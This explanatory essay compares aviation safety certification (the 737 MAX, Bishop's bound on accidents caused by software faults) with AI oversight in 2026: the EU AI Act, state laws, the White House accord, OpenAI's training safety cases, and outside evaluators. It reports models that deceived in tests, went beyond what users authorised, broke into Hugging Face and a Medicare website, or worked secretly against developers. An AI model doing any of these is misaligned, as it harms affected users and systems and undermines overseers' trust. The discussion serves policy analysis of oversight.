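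Within ten days, the FAA issued a directive telling crews how to respond to the fault. In December, its analysts estimated that the fault, if not repaired, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later. The FAA had identified the hazard through continuing oversight between the two crashes, but it relied on pilots to contain it.

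Counting crashes is a slow way to discover that a design is unsafe. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, calls for developers to look for earlier signs. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The developer also chooses safety performance indicators to test the safety case's claims while the vehicle is in use.

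Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that its cars pass too close to a cyclist no more than once in every 10,000 passes. If the fleet passes a million cyclists and comes too close to 300 of them, the rate is three times the claimed maximum. The claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the developer has to correct the car or the argument. An authority could rule that such a breach suspends the certificate.

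UL 4600 lets the developer choose the thresholds, and the developer may set them too loosely. Indicators also test only the claims written in the safety case. If the safety case never mentions horses, counting close passes to cyclists will not reveal that the car fails to recognise horses.

### Certificates that widen with experience

Testing cannot show before release that aircraft software fails less than once in a billion hours. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, therefore asks how many accidents a fault can cause before engineers remove it. His argument goes as follows:

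1. Suppose the software has one dangerous fault. Each time it causes a failure, engineers have a probability r of finding the fault and repairing it in every copy.
2. The fault causes 1/r failures on average before it is gone. If r is one in ten, that is ten failures.
3. If there are N such faults, they cause at most N/r failures on average.
4. A backup system or a pilot can often stop a failure from becoming an accident. If a failure leads to an accident with probability a, then:

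expected accidents ≤ N × a/r

The failure rate does not appear in the formula. A more frequent fault causes failures sooner, but engineers can also remove it sooner. The limit therefore holds even if testers badly underestimated the rate, provided the whole fleet stops during each repair.

In Bishop's example, the software has one dangerous fault, r is one in ten and a is one in 1,000. The limits are then ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the whole life of the fleet. If the fleet keeps flying during repairs, which take three months each, the limits rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Bishop assumes that the manufacturer sells ten units a month and that the software fails at most once in 10,000 hours of use.

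He calculates an average of 1.3 accidents per billion hours over five years, close to the usual target of one. This seems to be an error, because his own formula for the fleet's flying time gives about 7.9 million hours, not the 16 million he uses. The average should be about 2.6, still far below the 100 per billion hours expected without repairs.

The risk is also higher than average at first. If the software is as unreliable as the tests allow, the first aircraft fly with the full 100 accidents per billion hours, and the first ten failures occur within about seven months. Early passengers take a risk so that later ones can be safer. Bishop acknowledges this, and also that certification authorities did not accept arguments of this type. He suggests using his argument to support a main claim that the software has no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, his figures would still give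 about a 98% chance that the fault never caused an accident.

A provisional certificate could reduce the early risk. The authority would allow a few aircraft on easy routes, require the operator to report every failure, and permit wider use only after enough experience. Bishop points out that slower growth also reduces the number of failures that occur while engineers are working on a repair.

Littlewood and Strigini showed that a program whose only evidence of reliability is T hours without failure has an even chance of failing in the next T hours. A certificate could let the operator double the fleet's total hours at each step, with the fleet stopping at the first failure. If one failure in 1,000 becomes an accident, each doubling carries only about a one in 2,000 chance of an accident. Going from 1,000 hours to a billion takes about 20 doublings, so the operator should expect failures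 along the way and have staff ready to repair them.

OpenAI has adopted something similar for its models. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from isolated research systems to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI can also refuse to widen access, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deception than in the previous model, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was also too ready to go beyond what users had authorised.

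On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the same idea to the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and says these limits could rise as safeguards improve. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A shared measure makes companies easier to compare, but how well a model predicts text is only indirectly related to whether it will break into a computer.

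### When the first failure is a catastrophe

Bishop's argument depends on most failures being harmless. If every failure causes an accident, a is 1 and the formula becomes N/r. Even if engineers always repair a fault after its first failure, the limit is still one accident per fault. In the doubling example, the chance of an accident at each step rises from one in 2,000 to one in two.

The value of a is also hard to know in advance. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the 737 MAX fault and correct it within seconds. The software wrongly activated on three flights before the FAA grounded the fleet, and two of those flights crashed. Three flights are too few for a good estimate of a, but two crashes in three would be very unlikely if a were close to one in 1,000.

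Some hazards give a harmless warning first. A mine explosion needs both gas and a spark, so a mine manager can treat any reading above 1% methane as a failure and repair the cause before anything ignites. If the manager needs 20 such releases on average to find and remove the cause, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of exploding despite the alarms, the expected number of explosions is at most 0.002. But if nobody acts on the warnings, as at Burradon in 1860, the cause is never removed and this limit no longer applies. A provisional certificate for a gassy mine should therefore require repairs as well as readings.

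AI models spread much faster than aircraft. If a new chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in a million goes dangerously wrong, it fails dangerously 100 times a day. If the developer took 54 days to notice, as OpenAI did with the Medicare break-in, 5,400 failures would occur before anyone began a repair. Bishop also assumes that repairs don't introduce new faults, but retraining a language model to stop one behaviour can change others.

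The argument fails if the harm spreads beyond the developer's control. Once a chatbot has given somebody working instructions for a biological weapon, the developer cannot take them back by repairing the chatbot. For such a hazard, safe experience with a small group of users cannot justify wider access, because the group may not include anyone who wants a weapon. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as stress tests on isolated systems or proof that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Nuclear engineers had the same problem with their valves, so they tested them in a laboratory instead of relying on evidence from real pipe breaks.

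### Rules for AI in December 2026

Governments and companies have adopted several ways of checking AI systems, which observe quite different things:

| Arrangement | What somebody observes | How often | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk system and its technical documents | Before sale and after a substantial modification | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
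| EU post-market monitoring | The system's performance in use | Throughout its life | Postponed to the same dates |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' safety plans and serious incidents | Incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | New models, incidents and the risks of internal use | At release, within 72 hours and quarterly respectively | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
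| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance with safety rules | Audits once a year | Law starts in 2027, audits in 2028 |
| White House accord | Models in training and use, and the controls on them | Continuous controls, with separate audits | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and records | From day to day | Began in October 2026 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about selected models | One four-month project | Agreement signed in November 2026 |
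| OpenAI's safety cases | A training run and its safeguards | Before training continues, with live monitoring during it | The company's own guidelines |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a certificate with all five parts. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Before selling one, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers can assess most of the listed uses themselves, but an outside body must assess some biometric systems and many products. That body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. The body must suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer complies and the provider does not fix the problem.

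Five years is a long time for software. To keep confidence above 95% over that period, starting from 99%, the chance of the hazard arising would have to be below about 0.8% a year. The Act therefore relies heavily on its other provisions. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and the provider must collect data on the system's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents. A system that keeps learning can change without a new assessment if the provider described the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. This works for planned changes, but the developer of the coding assistant that gradually learned to refuse less would not have planned that change.

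The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The conformity assessment does not apply to a general-purpose model merely because it is powerful. Such models have separate duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both these and California's law. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models that only its staff use.

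According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the rules, Congress had proposals for mandatory audits and pre-release tests but had not passed them. State laws are further along. California allows 15 days for reporting a critical incident and New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare break-in, so either deadline would have brought it to light sooner only if the deadline had run from the break-in itself.

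National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that developers in New York must publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. Every quarter, the largest developers must also summarise the risks of models used internally. Internal use matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare website were still in testing.

An annual compliance audit like the one Illinois will require can reveal that a company ignored its own safety plan, but is less likely to reveal that the plan would fail under conditions nobody has tried. For example, American nuclear plants complied with a testing code for years even though their valves had not been shown to work against a strong flow.

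California went further in September 2026 with new laws that set up a system of independent organisations to assess AI systems and models, and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that in November the state also recommended legislation with ongoing oversight of developers.

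The White House accord of September 2026 combines continuous monitoring with checks on that monitoring. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, much as a proof test checks a gas alarm. An outside auditor checks the monitoring independently, and a committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

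The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting in December, the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of that month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim for the board committee to meet by then. Until the standards exist, it is hard to know what an auditor's approval would mean.

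The FAA can ground an aircraft, but most of these arrangements give no outside authority a similarly simple way to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would provide one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model could be expected, before long, to cause over $1 billion of damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. That threshold would exclude most early warnings. The Medicare break-in, for instance, seems to have done little damage, but Bishop's argument depends on engineers acting on harmless failures of this kind.

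### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI proposed its own form of provisional approval in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The paper argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

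Unlike a list of passed tests, a safety case has to explain why the tests are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument about safety in a given context. The context matters as much as the tests, because a case for a model with no internet connection no longer holds once the model gets online.

OpenAI's guidelines address several weaknesses that its agents exposed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes live monitoring, records that agents cannot alter, and limits on how far a model may recognise tests, beyond which training must stop. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The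 automatic pause would not have helped before the Hugging Face attack, because staff saw an early alert and let the test continue.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. The managers who can veto a training run also work for the company conducting it. Outside evaluators could reduce this conflict of interest, but their access is limited too.

### Cost, secrecy and independence

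In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and calls the result of such audits "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

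Krell's objection is sound if the evaluators try to read everything. Apollo's team of six will have about 3,800 working hours over four months at OpenAI, enough to read about 23,000 sessions at ten minutes each. If they chose the sessions at random and found nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad sessions would be about one in 7,700, or 130 a day for a company that runs a million sessions a day. But evaluators can learn more in the same time by testing the company's monitors with staged misbehaviour, since a working monitor covers every session.

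OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anews reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. If every company has to meet the same requirements, a cautious one falls less far behind its rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. However, a body run by the largest developers might set rules that favor them.

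Frequent reassessment can also delay repairs. If every change needs three months of approval, a model with a known fault may stay in use for that long. To avoid this delay, aviation authorities order urgent repairs through directives, without repeating the whole certification. An AI certificate could similarly allow an urgent safety update at once and require the full tests soon afterwards, but the developer would need to limit use of the updated model until those tests are complete.

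Secrecy is a harder problem because some information should stay secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious users or reveal commercial details of training. The company's solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR still cannot see customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

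OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has tighter limits. Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether tests or internal use have shown such behaviour, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

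A certificate should list refused requests for evidence in the same way as untested conditions, because a reader who knows that evidence is missing can put less weight on the result. The reader still has to trust the evaluator's judgement of evidence that nobody else can see.

That trust is difficult when the company chooses its own evaluators. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI decides, and access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Coal operators had similar control over the evidence when they chose which shifts to sample for dust. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

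Supporters of independent audits often compare them to financial audits, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* does. The comparison also weakens their case. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading.

Better evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.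 These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

A pollution reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI model's intentions, so the same reforms might achieve less in AI. But auditors can be paid from a common fund and assigned at random whatever they measure. California's new registry could give the state a pool of auditors to draw from.
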